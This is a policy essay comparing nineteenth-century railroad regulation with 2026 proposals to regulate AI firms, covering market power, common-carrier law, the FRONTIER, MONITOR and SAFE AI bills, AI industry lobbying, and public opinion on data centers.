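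Bullock takes the industry's worry seriously. Early rules can lock in a bad approach, and he thinks frontier AI development is largely interstate commerce that Congress should ideally regulate. Fu and Phillips-Robins also see model development as a national market, because training is expensive and serving another customer is cheap. They suggest starting with federal transparency rules, which is roughly where the FRONTIER Act begins.

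The railroad record gives states another argument for keeping some power. Texas's commission could set railroad rates fifteen years before the federal commission could. If the 1887 act had preempted all state railroad laws, Texas shippers would have had no commission with that power during those years. A weak federal AI law that preempted all state AI laws could leave a similar gap.

A federal floor avoids that gap but gives companies less uniformity. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within seven days. New York's 72-hour rule would remain in force, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day rule. Comparing whole laws would be harder because neither state's law is more protective on every point. California protects whistleblowers, which New York does not, but New York requires faster reports. Congress would have to say whether courts should compare state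 and federal law as a whole or rule by rule, and who should decide.

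## Proposals to regulate AI firms as utilities or through a federal agency

Railroad reformers wanted rules on what a company could charge and whom it had to serve, and a permanent agency to enforce them. Most proposals for AI adopt either the rules or the agency. Some law professors want to apply the old rules on price and service to AI firms, while the main bills in Congress would create a regulator that checks models for danger but does not regulate prices.

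### Tools from the railroad era

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that a few companies control the technology on which a booming market of AI applications depends. They think the law of "networks, platforms, and utilities" already has suitable tools. A non-discrimination rule would make a company serve its customers on equal terms, and rate regulation would limit its prices. Structural separation would stop a company from owning certain combinations of businesses. Interoperability rules would help customers combine or replace suppliers.

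Separation addresses a problem that a non-discrimination rule would leave in place. Suppose a cloud company spends $6 million a year on the computing that a start-up needs and charges the start-up $10 million for it. The start-up has $2 million in other costs, so it needs $12 million from customers to break even. With the same other costs, the cloud company could sell a competing product for $11 million and make $3 million. A non-discrimination rule would require it to charge its own product team $10 million too, but that money would stay within the company, so it could still undercut the start-up. Congress faced a similar problem in 1906, when it barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves.

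The cloud company in this example would have made $4 million just by renting out its computers. Undercutting the start-up therefore pays only if the company can raise prices once the start-up is gone, or gains in some other way. That makes the abuse less likely than it first appears.

Narechania and Sitaraman also propose public options, which are government-run services that compete with private ones. Their proposal is milder than the Populists' plan for the railroads because private companies would stay in business. A public cloud could rent computing to universities and start-ups, but it would have to buy its chips from the same suppliers as everyone else.

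Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI does not change too fast to regulate, because its supply chain is fairly stable even though its products change quickly. They prefer rules set in advance to antitrust suits, and they warn that waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves. Their case is much stronger for some parts of the supply chain than for others.

### Chips, cloud and models

Chips are the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. When chips are scarce, a supplier's choice of customers can decide who gets to train a large model, which is a reasonable argument for a duty to serve customers on equal terms. Narechania and Sitaraman also raise the danger that a single company or location could fail. Protecting against that would take a second source of supply, which a price cap would not provide.

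Separation could even backfire here. Google's AI chips are one of the main challenges to Nvidia, so a rule keeping cloud companies out of the chip business would have protected Nvidia.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, the part of the AI industry that most resembles a Chicago grain elevator. Model developers have to go through the cloud to reach their customers, and cloud providers sometimes compete with them. Switching providers can also be expensive, because a company that has kept years of records in one cloud has to move them, rewrite software that relied on the old provider's tools and retrain its staff.

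Switching AI models is usually easier than switching railroads was. A software company that reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection between two programs, can send the same question to a competitor's model and compare the answers. Many customers can use two or three models at once, whereas a farmer could hardly ship the same wheat on two railroads. A company that switches still has to test the new model, though, and a chatbot that remembers a user's past conversations is harder to leave.

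In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review, Goldstein and Salib (2026) count "three—maybe three and a half" companies at the top of the model market: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and perhaps xAI. At the end of 2026, the first three still had the strongest public models. Goldstein and Salib put developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about six months behind. The best of these models now come from China.

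### Is a model like a railroad track?

Training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so the railroad cost formula fits quite well:

C(q) = F + mq

Here F is the cost of training, q is the number of requests and m is the computing cost of each request. Goldstein and Salib report that GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train and that some people have guessed $1 billion for GPT-5. They estimate that answering ChatGPT's users costs perhaps $5 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was more than $13 billion.

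The essay defines a natural monopoly as a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. On these numbers, AI is a natural monopoly, because a second company has to pay for a second training run. Goldstein and Salib answer that what matters is how large the fixed cost is compared with the market. The table shows the total cost of serving the same customers with one, two or three companies, with the earlier example of a railroad between a river city and Chicago for comparison.

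| | One company | Two companies | Three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, $1 billion for training and $5 billion for running | $6 billion | $7 billion (+17%) | $8 billion (+33%) |
| AI, $5 billion for training and $5 billion for running | $10 billion | $15 billion (+50%) | $20 billion (+100%) |
| Railroad, $100,000 for track and $60,000 for running | $160,000 | $260,000 (+63%) | $360,000 (+125%) |

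By the essay's figures, competition between AI companies wastes much less than competition between railroads. An extra 17 percent may well be worth paying for better products and lower profit margins. But the first row probably understates the fixed cost, which should include research and failed training runs. A leading developer also has to train a new model every year or so, while railroad track lasts for decades. If the total came to $5 billion a year, an AI company's costs would look much more like a railroad's.

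Goldstein and Salib's stronger argument is that firms behind the leaders can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. If laying track had become cheaper that fast, they write, the railroads would not have been "an especially pernicious natural monopoly". In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which was far better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out research costs, but Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI's published figure did too.

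But halving every eight months is slower than it sounds. Suppose the leader has 900 million users and the costs in the first row of the table, which come to $6.67 per user. If a rival with 90 million users could offer the leader's current model only after a delay, it would have the following costs.

| Rival's model | Training cost | Total cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| Trained now | $1 billion | $16.67 |
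| Equally good, trained 8 months later | $500 million | $11.11 |
| Equally good, trained 24 months later | $125 million | $6.94 |
| Open-weight model that somebody else trained | $0 | $5.56 |

The rival would have to be two years behind before its costs came close to the leader's. By then the leader would have moved on, and the essay cites another Epoch AI estimate that the cost of the largest training runs doubles every eight months. A follower can do better by aiming for a slightly weaker model, because performance improves slowly as training costs rise. But the last row makes the biggest difference. Competition at the model layer depends heavily on companies such as DeepSeek continuing to give their models away, which they may stop doing. Narechania and Sitaraman expect open-source models to be an imperfect substitute for other competition. Anyone who runs one at scale still needs chips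 and a cloud.

The two sides also disagree about user data. If more users give a company more data to improve its model, a small lead could keep growing. Goldstein and Salib think this mattered more before late 2024, when developers improved models mainly by training them on more human writing. Since then the most important method has been reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Engineers can build those environments without a huge number of users. They could still use records of what users ask for to decide which environments to build, so the advantage of having more users has probably shrunk but not disappeared.

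AI prices have fallen fast. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words) for its o3 model in the first half of 2025 and $1.25 for the better GPT-5 that August. Competition could explain the drop, but a monopoly may also cut its prices when its costs fall. Railroad rates also fell for much of the late nineteenth century, including at times when farmers had good reason to complain.

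New companies have also beaten old ones. In 2017 Google had money, computers and the newly invented transformer, the design behind modern language models. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it, though they needed extraordinary sums to do so. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion and went public in November at $1.3 trillion. Investors evidently don't expect cheap followers to take all the profit. But they may simply expect the market to become enormous, so the valuation is weak evidence of monopoly.

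Even if market power did develop, Goldstein and Salib would do nothing about it for now. They compare market power to a patent, which rewards an inventor by allowing high prices for a while. They think price regulation would be especially harmful because it would weaken that reward.

Setting a fair price would be hard in any case. Under the old rule of a fair return on fair value, a regulator would have to value the model. If the replacement value of a $1 billion model halved every eight months, it would be about $354 million after a year. A company limited to a return on that value would need to recover the other $646 million through its first year's prices, so the regulator would have to guess the rate of decline in advance.

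Goldstein and Salib make the stronger argument about today's models. But their essay deliberately leaves out chips and cloud computing, so they don't answer Narechania and Sitaraman on the most concentrated parts of the supply chain.

### Which AI services could be common carriers?

Because *Nebbia* ended the special category of regulated businesses, a new law could impose a duty to serve on AI companies without proof that they are monopolies. Existing federal communications law would be a poor substitute because it treats telephone companies as common carriers but exempts "information services", which include services for generating, storing or processing information over a network. Chatbots fit that definition even better than broadband does. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that broadband providers fell under the exemption and struck down rules requiring them to treat all internet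 traffic alike.

Courts have used several tests to decide whether a business is a common carrier. The oldest is whether it offers to serve everyone on the same terms. In communications cases, courts also ask whether customers send messages of their own choosing. Renting out cloud computers comes close to passing both tests, since the customer decides what to run. A chatbot only partly passes the first, because nearly anyone can sign up but developers forbid some uses. It largely fails the second because it writes the reply itself.

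Other tests depend on the company's position. Justice Joseph Bradley's test after *Munn* was whether people are compelled to use a practical monopoly. That might cover some chip and cloud suppliers, but probably not a chatbot with several good competitors. Justice Stephen Field's narrower test was whether the government had granted the company a special privilege. A tax break for a data center is a much smaller privilege than the power to take land for a railroad.

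A duty to serve everyone could also conflict with safety, because a developer might need to cut off a customer who was trying to build a weapon. Common carriers never had to accept dangerous goods, and a law could include the same exception for AI firms, but someone would have to decide which requests are dangerous. A company could also misuse the exception to shut out a competitor.

### The free-speech objection

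AI companies can argue that some rules interfere with their freedom of speech, an argument railroads could not make about freight rates. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) strengthened the AI companies' argument.

The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both laws back to the lower courts because they had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts in a feed, and that a state cannot override those choices merely to produce a better balance of opinions. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing separately, wanted the lower courts to keep considering whether the platforms were common carriers.

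A law dictating how a chatbot answers political questions would be open to challenge under this reasoning. The developer's lawyers would argue that it had trained the model to answer in a certain way, much as an editor chooses what to print. It is less clear that every answer is the company's speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

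The objection is much weaker against a rule about chips or cloud computing, or one that requires a developer to charge all business customers the same price for access to its model. Such a rule regulates sales without restricting the model's output.

Market power can also affect whether courts uphold a regulation of speech. In 1997 the Court upheld, five to four, a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, even though choosing channels is a form of speech. It did so partly because a cable company controlled the line into the home. An AI developer with several strong competitors doesn't control its customers' access to information in that way. Under *Nebbia*, a government doesn't have to show a monopoly to regulate prices, but courts could still consider monopoly when a rule affects an AI developer's speech.

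Safety laws would face their own legal challenges. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report whether a model can help someone make a pathogen should be easier to defend, because such a report is more factual. A law that requires government approval before release would be harder to defend, particularly for open-weight models, because a developer could argue that the law forces it to get permission to publish.

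### The federal bills of 2026

The bills in Congress don't depend on the monopoly argument. A dangerous model would be no less dangerous if fifty companies competed to sell it, just as bad couplers were no less dangerous on railroads with many competitors.

Congress had a small federal office to build on, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June the House science committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

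The July bill relied on private inspectors, called independent verification organizations, which an under secretary of commerce would license and oversee. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce the bill.

The regulator got little attention. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill established the under secretary in one line of its definitions and let the commerce secretary choose the person. That official would have to write the rules for companies' safety plans and for inspectors, including those on inspectors' conflicts of interest. The Interstate Commerce Act, by contrast, specified its commissioners' terms and conflict-of-interest rules.

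Pressure for stronger powers grew in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and others in a letter asking the Senate for binding, government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

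Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law. Companies that accept regulation often prefer a mild version, as the railroads did when they favored a commission over court-enforced rules.

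By early December, members of Congress had made three main proposals to regulate AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
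|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revision outlined November 19 | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who checks the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Government must approve each advanced model first | Model must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |

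The MONITOR Act would most clearly shift the burden of delay to the company, which would have to wait if the regulator did nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards, the regulator would have to act to stop a release. This difference is important because the first federal railroad commission had to go to court when a company ignored its orders. But a licensing office with too few staff could also hold up harmless models for months, and the largest companies could most easily withstand the delay.

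The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would help a business hacked by another company's AI agent, since the business has no contract with the developer and no way to see what went wrong.

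The draft would also let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit the resources they put into developing new models. No railroad commission had a power like this. Limits on resources would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can measure how much computing a company uses, but people disagree about how to measure a model's abilities. CAISI could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

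The weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those provisions would start in July 2028. In November, Hashim and colleagues reported that some people expected AI systems to be able to train more powerful successors on their own by the summer of 2027. They also quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who gave about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year. Railroads had more than seven years to fit automatic couplers, and the danger hardly changed in that time. The forecasts about AI may be wrong, but if they are right, the danger could grow before most of the Act takes effect.

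None of the three proposals was close to passing. The Congress elected in 2024 ends in early January 2027, and the next one will have to start with new bills. Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor in December. Obernolte, who had led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, was still talking to her but had not formally joined the revised version. The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. An executive demand can take effect faster than a law, but a president can drop it without asking Congress.

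In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A ban differs from public utility regulation, which assumes that people need a service and should get it on fair terms. Even the Populists wanted the trains to keep running. The SAFE AI Act falls somewhere between a ban and utility regulation, since its limits on growth could stop some kinds of AI development for a time. A regulator could later loosen those limits, but only Congress could lift a permanent ban.

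## Which conditions of railroad regulation hold for AI firms

Several conditions helped the farmers and merchants who wanted to regulate railroads. They could see what they were losing, many of them belonged to organizations that met all year, and the track couldn't move to another state. No campaign had all the conditions in the table below. Illinois, for example, got its railroad commission before the Grange had much influence there. At the end of 2026, most of these conditions hold at least partly for campaigns against data centers, but fewer hold for attempts to regulate AI models.

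| Condition | Railroads and elevators | Data centers | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large group with the same visible money loss | Shippers at stations with one railroad | Partly present: power bills | Absent |
| A standing membership organization | The Grange, later the Farmers' Alliance | Partly present: local groups | Absent |
| Allies among other businesses | Merchants, oil refiners, manufacturers | Partly present: some farmers | Partly present: one leading developer |
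| Assets that cannot leave the state | Track and elevators | Partly present: only once built | Absent |
| A legal doctrine ready to hand | Common carrier law, then *Munn* | Present: zoning and utility law | Partly present: weaker for rules about a model's answers |
| States free to act first | Yes, until *Wabash* for interstate freight | Present | Present, until Congress or a court intervenes |
| A harm that can be measured | Posted rates, accident counts | Present: noise, water, power costs | Partly present: incidents, but not risks |
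| An industry not yet politically dominant | Doubtful | Present | Present |

### Losses that people can see

A farmer in 1870 knew the rate at his station and could compare it with the rate in the next town. The nearest AI equivalent is a household's power bill. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adult citizens, found that only 14 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on what households pay for utilities. But families in Ohio and Georgia pay different companies regulated by different state commissions, so they don't share one loss as shippers along the same railroad did.

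Most people who use AI models don't think they are losing anything. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February. Thirty percent of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it.

Workers are more likely to develop a shared grievance. In the Annenberg survey, 41 percent of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The survey measured fear of losses, not actual losses, and people who do lose their jobs may not know whether AI was the reason. But this uncertainty might not stop a movement, since farmers blamed the railroads for hardships caused largely by swings in crop prices. If many people in the same occupations lost their jobs within a few years, AI models could quickly have the kind of opponents that railroads had.

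### Many opponents, few members

Americans have become more worried about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi 2026) reports that half of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in June 2025, up from 37 percent in 2021. In the Annenberg survey, 65 percent of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77 percent among Democrats, 53 percent among Republicans, and 43 percent even among people who expected AI's effects to be very positive.

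These opinions may not decide many votes. *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026) reports a February 2026 Gallup poll in which 29 percent of Americans named government or political leadership as the country's most important problem, 20 percent immigration, 11 percent the economy and 8 percent inflation. Data centers may matter more at the polls. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of November's voters opposed building them in their community. But voters who oppose data centers can still choose a candidate for other reasons.

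Many people who want regulation also doubt that the government can do it well. Pew found that 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively. From 2024 to 2026 that share rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans, probably because the presidency changed hands. Southern Democrats may similarly have opposed the 1874 railroad bill because they distrusted a federal government run by the other party.

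The Grange could turn opinion into steady pressure because it had members who kept meeting. In early 1874 it had half a million members, a little over 1 percent of the population. The same share today would be about 4 million people. Nobody seems to have counted the members of the local groups that oppose data centers. A group that forms to stop one project can lose its purpose once the council votes. AI campaign groups also have nothing like the Grange's cooperatives to keep people in them.

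Labor unions and farm organizations are the closest substitutes for the Grange. They already have dues-paying members, and some have taken part in campaigns over AI. They exist mainly for other purposes, but that was also true of the Grange.

### Customers, rivals and investors

Merchants strengthened the railroad campaigns because they had money, lawyers and a direct interest in rates. Companies that buy AI could strengthen a campaign for AI regulation in the same way, but most have little reason to. AI prices have fallen, and a business can usually switch models more easily than a merchant in Davenport could switch railroads. Strict rules on models might also raise a business's costs or delay products it wants. The companies most likely to campaign are start-ups that rent computing from a cloud company and compete with it. Independent oil refiners were in a similar position when they complained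 to Congress about railroad rebates.

So far, the most prominent business ally of AI regulation is Anthropic, itself a frontier AI firm. It supported California's safety law and has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, a political network that favors stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. A company can be a useful ally and still want mild rules, like the railroads that supported the Elkins Act but fought the stronger Hepburn Act.

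AI firms also have a broader range of investors than the railroads did. Few Iowans owned stock in their state's railroads in the 1880s. Thompson (2025), in *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*, reports that AI-related stocks had produced 75 percent of the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since November 2022. Anyone whose retirement savings track that index has some stake in the industry, which may make it harder to win public support for a law that threatens its profits.

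Thompson points out that government loans and land grants helped pay for the transcontinental railroads, while private companies have paid for most of the AI build-out. Reuben Benjamin argued for regulating the railroads because the state had lent them its power to take land. That argument applies only weakly to a data center with a tax break. Since *Nebbia*, though, governments have not needed such an argument to regulate prices.

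States have less control over an AI model than over a railroad's track. A finished data center, like track, stays where it is, but a company can copy a trained model to computers in another state. A state can still regulate what companies sell to its residents, which is roughly how the new frontier AI laws work.

### Callander's race between lawmakers and the lobby

Lawmakers who wait for better evidence may find that the industry has gained enough political power to block the rules they need. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes this as a race. People can discover many of a technology's harms only by using it, so lawmakers learn faster as the industry grows, but the industry's political power grows too.

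Callander's chapter has no equations or figures, but a simple example shows how the race works. Suppose an industry can count on 5 votes in a legislature of 100, and that number grows by half each year. It reaches about 25 in the fifth year and becomes a majority, at about 57, in the seventh. Lawmakers can still pass the right rule if they find it in five years, but not if they need eight. Slowing the industry might not help, because under Callander's assumptions lawmakers would then learn more slowly too. Ways of learning that don't depend on the industry's growth, such as laboratory tests, would help more, but Callander thinks such tests can reveal only part of a technology's effect on society.

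Callander attributes a lobby's strength to numbers (how many votes the industry and its suppliers have), message (how sympathetic the public is), money, and coverage (whether its votes are in the right places to win elections). Farmers had little money, but they were numerous and lived in many districts. AI firms are rich and unpopular. AI political funds spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress in 2026 (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That equals about 0.6 percent of OpenAI's revenue for 2025, so the industry could easily have spent more. Data centers give the industry a presence in many districts, but they have also created opposition there.

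The railroads don't fit this account very well. The historian Richard White told Thompson that the transcontinentals created modern political lobbying and were "the ones who buy Congress by and large". Illinois railroads blocked most regulation bills during the 1860s. Yet public control grew stronger between 1870 and 1910, even though the railroads remained rich and well connected. Callander's model assumes that lawmakers' position weakens with time, but the railroads' customers were getting organized too. The railroads' resistance still left shippers with years of weak enforcement, so acting early has advantages even if acting late is possible.

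Callander also worries that companies that succeed early can lobby for standards that favor their own technology. Later companies may copy them to avoid a political fight, and better designs could then go untried.

Callander proposes two remedies. One is for Congress to give authority over AI to an independent agency. A lobby would find this hard to overturn because most laws need 60 votes in the Senate. But the same rule makes the agency hard to create, and Callander accepts that the industry might capture it. The other is to shape the industry so that no company combines great wealth with many jobs and a popular message. He hopes AI firms would then compete in politics as well as in business, and reveal what they know about the technology while lobbying against each other.

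### What AI money bought in 2026

AI firms were already divided in the 2026 elections, even though no law had divided them. The main funds on both sides were super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First was founded to oppose it.

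The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained much less from Bores's defeat than it could have.

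After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The largest of these expenditures was $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

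The cryptocurrency industry, which Callander uses as his warning, did not do much better. It was the largest political contributor of the 2024 elections, and its main fund, Fairshake, claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat. Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning in 2026, but he won. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White had earlier counted results for both industries in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) and found that they had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then.

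The results suggest that a rich lobby can lose its power to frighten politicians, but they don't isolate the effect of AI money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Some of the Republicans these funds supported would have lost anyway. Money can also influence legislation without winning an election. A legislator who has watched a fund spend $8 million against a colleague may decide not to sponsor the next AI bill, and election results would not show that decision.

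Companies can also choose which level of government to lobby. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, describes how OpenAI's top strategist promoted a state-by-state approach called "reverse federalism" while its president helped fund a super PAC that sought to override state laws. A company that pursues both approaches can put its effort into whichever produces milder rules.

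### Does AI need a Grange?

Some comparisons of AI with the railroads, such as Wooldridge's *AI's Future May Be Written in Railroads' Past* (2025), focus on the investment boom. Others draw lessons from the farmers. The R Street Institute's *AI Needs a Grange* (2026), by Eli Lehrer and Francesca de Quesada Covey, argues that the Grangers objected to companies making decisions that could ruin a community without asking its residents, not to railroads or big business as such. The essay concludes that communities should have good information about AI and make most of the decisions that affect them. It adds that governments should centralize authority only when a problem crosses community lines, and that towns should never try to regulate AI models.

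The Grange's members complained mainly about prices, though the Grange said it was no enemy of the railroads. Local decisions had not protected farmers from high prices. Towns had lost most of their bargaining power once the track was built, so farmers turned to the states. This history supports Lehrer and de Quesada Covey's view that a town can't regulate an AI model, but it is a poor argument for leaving data centers mainly to towns, because towns can again compete for the same project.

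Lehrer and de Quesada Covey also write that state regulation of railroads "didn't work and proved impossible anyway", which is wrong about traffic within a state. Illinois kept its commission for more than forty years, and after *Wabash* Texas created one with power over rates. In the other Granger states, legislatures repealed the rate laws; courts had not struck them down.

The claim is more accurate for interstate freight, whose rates the states could no longer regulate after *Wabash*. But shippers then waited until 1906 for a federal commission with clear power to set maximum rates.

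Lehmann (2026) argues in *Trump Can’t Stop the Populist Uprising Against Data Centers* that the conditions that produced the Populists have returned, with AI billionaires in place of the railroad owners. He cites a Heatmap News poll in which 75 percent of people opposed building data centers near them and 15 percent supported it. A year earlier, opinion had been almost evenly divided. When President Trump urged his supporters at the end of August to "let Data Reign", many of them replied angrily on his own social network.

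The anger at data centers is real, but many opponents simply want to keep them out, whereas the Populists wanted public ownership of the railroads. The Populists also failed as a party, even though they could build on the Farmers' Alliance. In 2026, candidates who had criticized data centers won as Democrats, often while making promises on other subjects too. Their approach was closer to that of the Texas farmers, who got their railroad commission by working through James Hogg and an established party.

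### Foreign rivals

A rule that slows American AI developers could help their Chinese rivals, whereas an Iowa rate law could not shift the state's grain traffic to a foreign railroad. Trump has extended the argument about Chinese rivals to data centers, saying that China "could not be happier" about the movement against them.

Voters seem less worried than politicians about falling behind China in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of adults called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not important at all. Thirty-six percent thought China was ahead, and 12 percent thought the United States was. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in April a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred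 stricter rules even when told that this might cost the country its lead. Support for stricter rules could fall if China took a lead that voters noticed.

The strength of the argument depends on how much the rule delays new models. If American developers are six months ahead and a safety test delays each new model by one month, they would still be five months ahead. A year's wait for a license could eliminate the lead, while publishing a safety plan would hardly affect it.

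Foreign models that anyone can download are harder to regulate. The United States can fine a company that does business there, but it can't recall a file that people have already copied. Bryson, in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, thinks that reach across borders is the only new feature of today's large technology companies. She proposes treaties that governments could join or leave, which would give a larger share of the companies' taxes to governments that help enforce the rules. Congress already had the authority to regulate railroad traffic that crossed state lines, but no international body has similar authority over AI, and a government that profits from weak rules might prefer to stay out of such treaties.

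### The speed of change

Railroad regulators could take years to decide a case because track and freight cars changed slowly. The merchants of Troy, Alabama, waited almost five and a half years from their complaint until the Supreme Court ruled against them. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that AI training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train when the merchants complained would have cost about $360,000 to train by the time of the ruling.

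Fixed numbers in an AI law go out of date quickly. California's safety law applies only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, but developers may later build equally capable models with much less. Letting a regulator change the threshold would help. Minnesota made a similar change in 1874, when it replaced its fixed limits on railroad rates with a board that could adjust them. Duties such as reporting accidents depend less on the state of the technology.

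The speed at which AI changes also makes organizing harder. The Grange took six years to reach half a million members, but the railroads changed little in that time.

### Harms that nobody sees on a bill

A farmer who was overcharged $5 per carload lost money every time he shipped. By contrast, some of the most serious dangers of AI, such as a developer losing control of a model or someone using one to make a weapon, do most people no harm until they happen. If there were a one-in-ten chance each year of an incident that caused $1 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $100 million a year, or about 29 cents per American. Few people would join an organization over 29 cents, although the victims would lose far more and the figure doesn't include deaths.

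The campaign for safer trains is a closer parallel to AI regulation than the fight over rates. But brakemen knew that coupling cars was dangerous, and the Interstate Commerce Commission could count thousands of injuries a year. A rare disaster gives much less warning. A disaster with a 5 percent chance of happening each year has about a 60 percent chance of not happening for ten years, and opponents of regulation could cite each year without one as evidence that the danger was imaginary.

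California requires AI firms to report incidents, and New York soon will. These reports could supply some of the missing numbers. If they include near misses, they could do for AI safety what the commission's accident figures did for train safety, before anyone has suffered the worst outcome.

People may also support rules against a danger they haven't experienced. In Pew's February survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. But they would find it harder to tell whether a company obeys those rules. A farmer knew when he paid his freight bill that the railroad had ignored the legal rate, but the public would learn that a developer had skipped a safety test only from an inspector, a whistleblower or the company itself.
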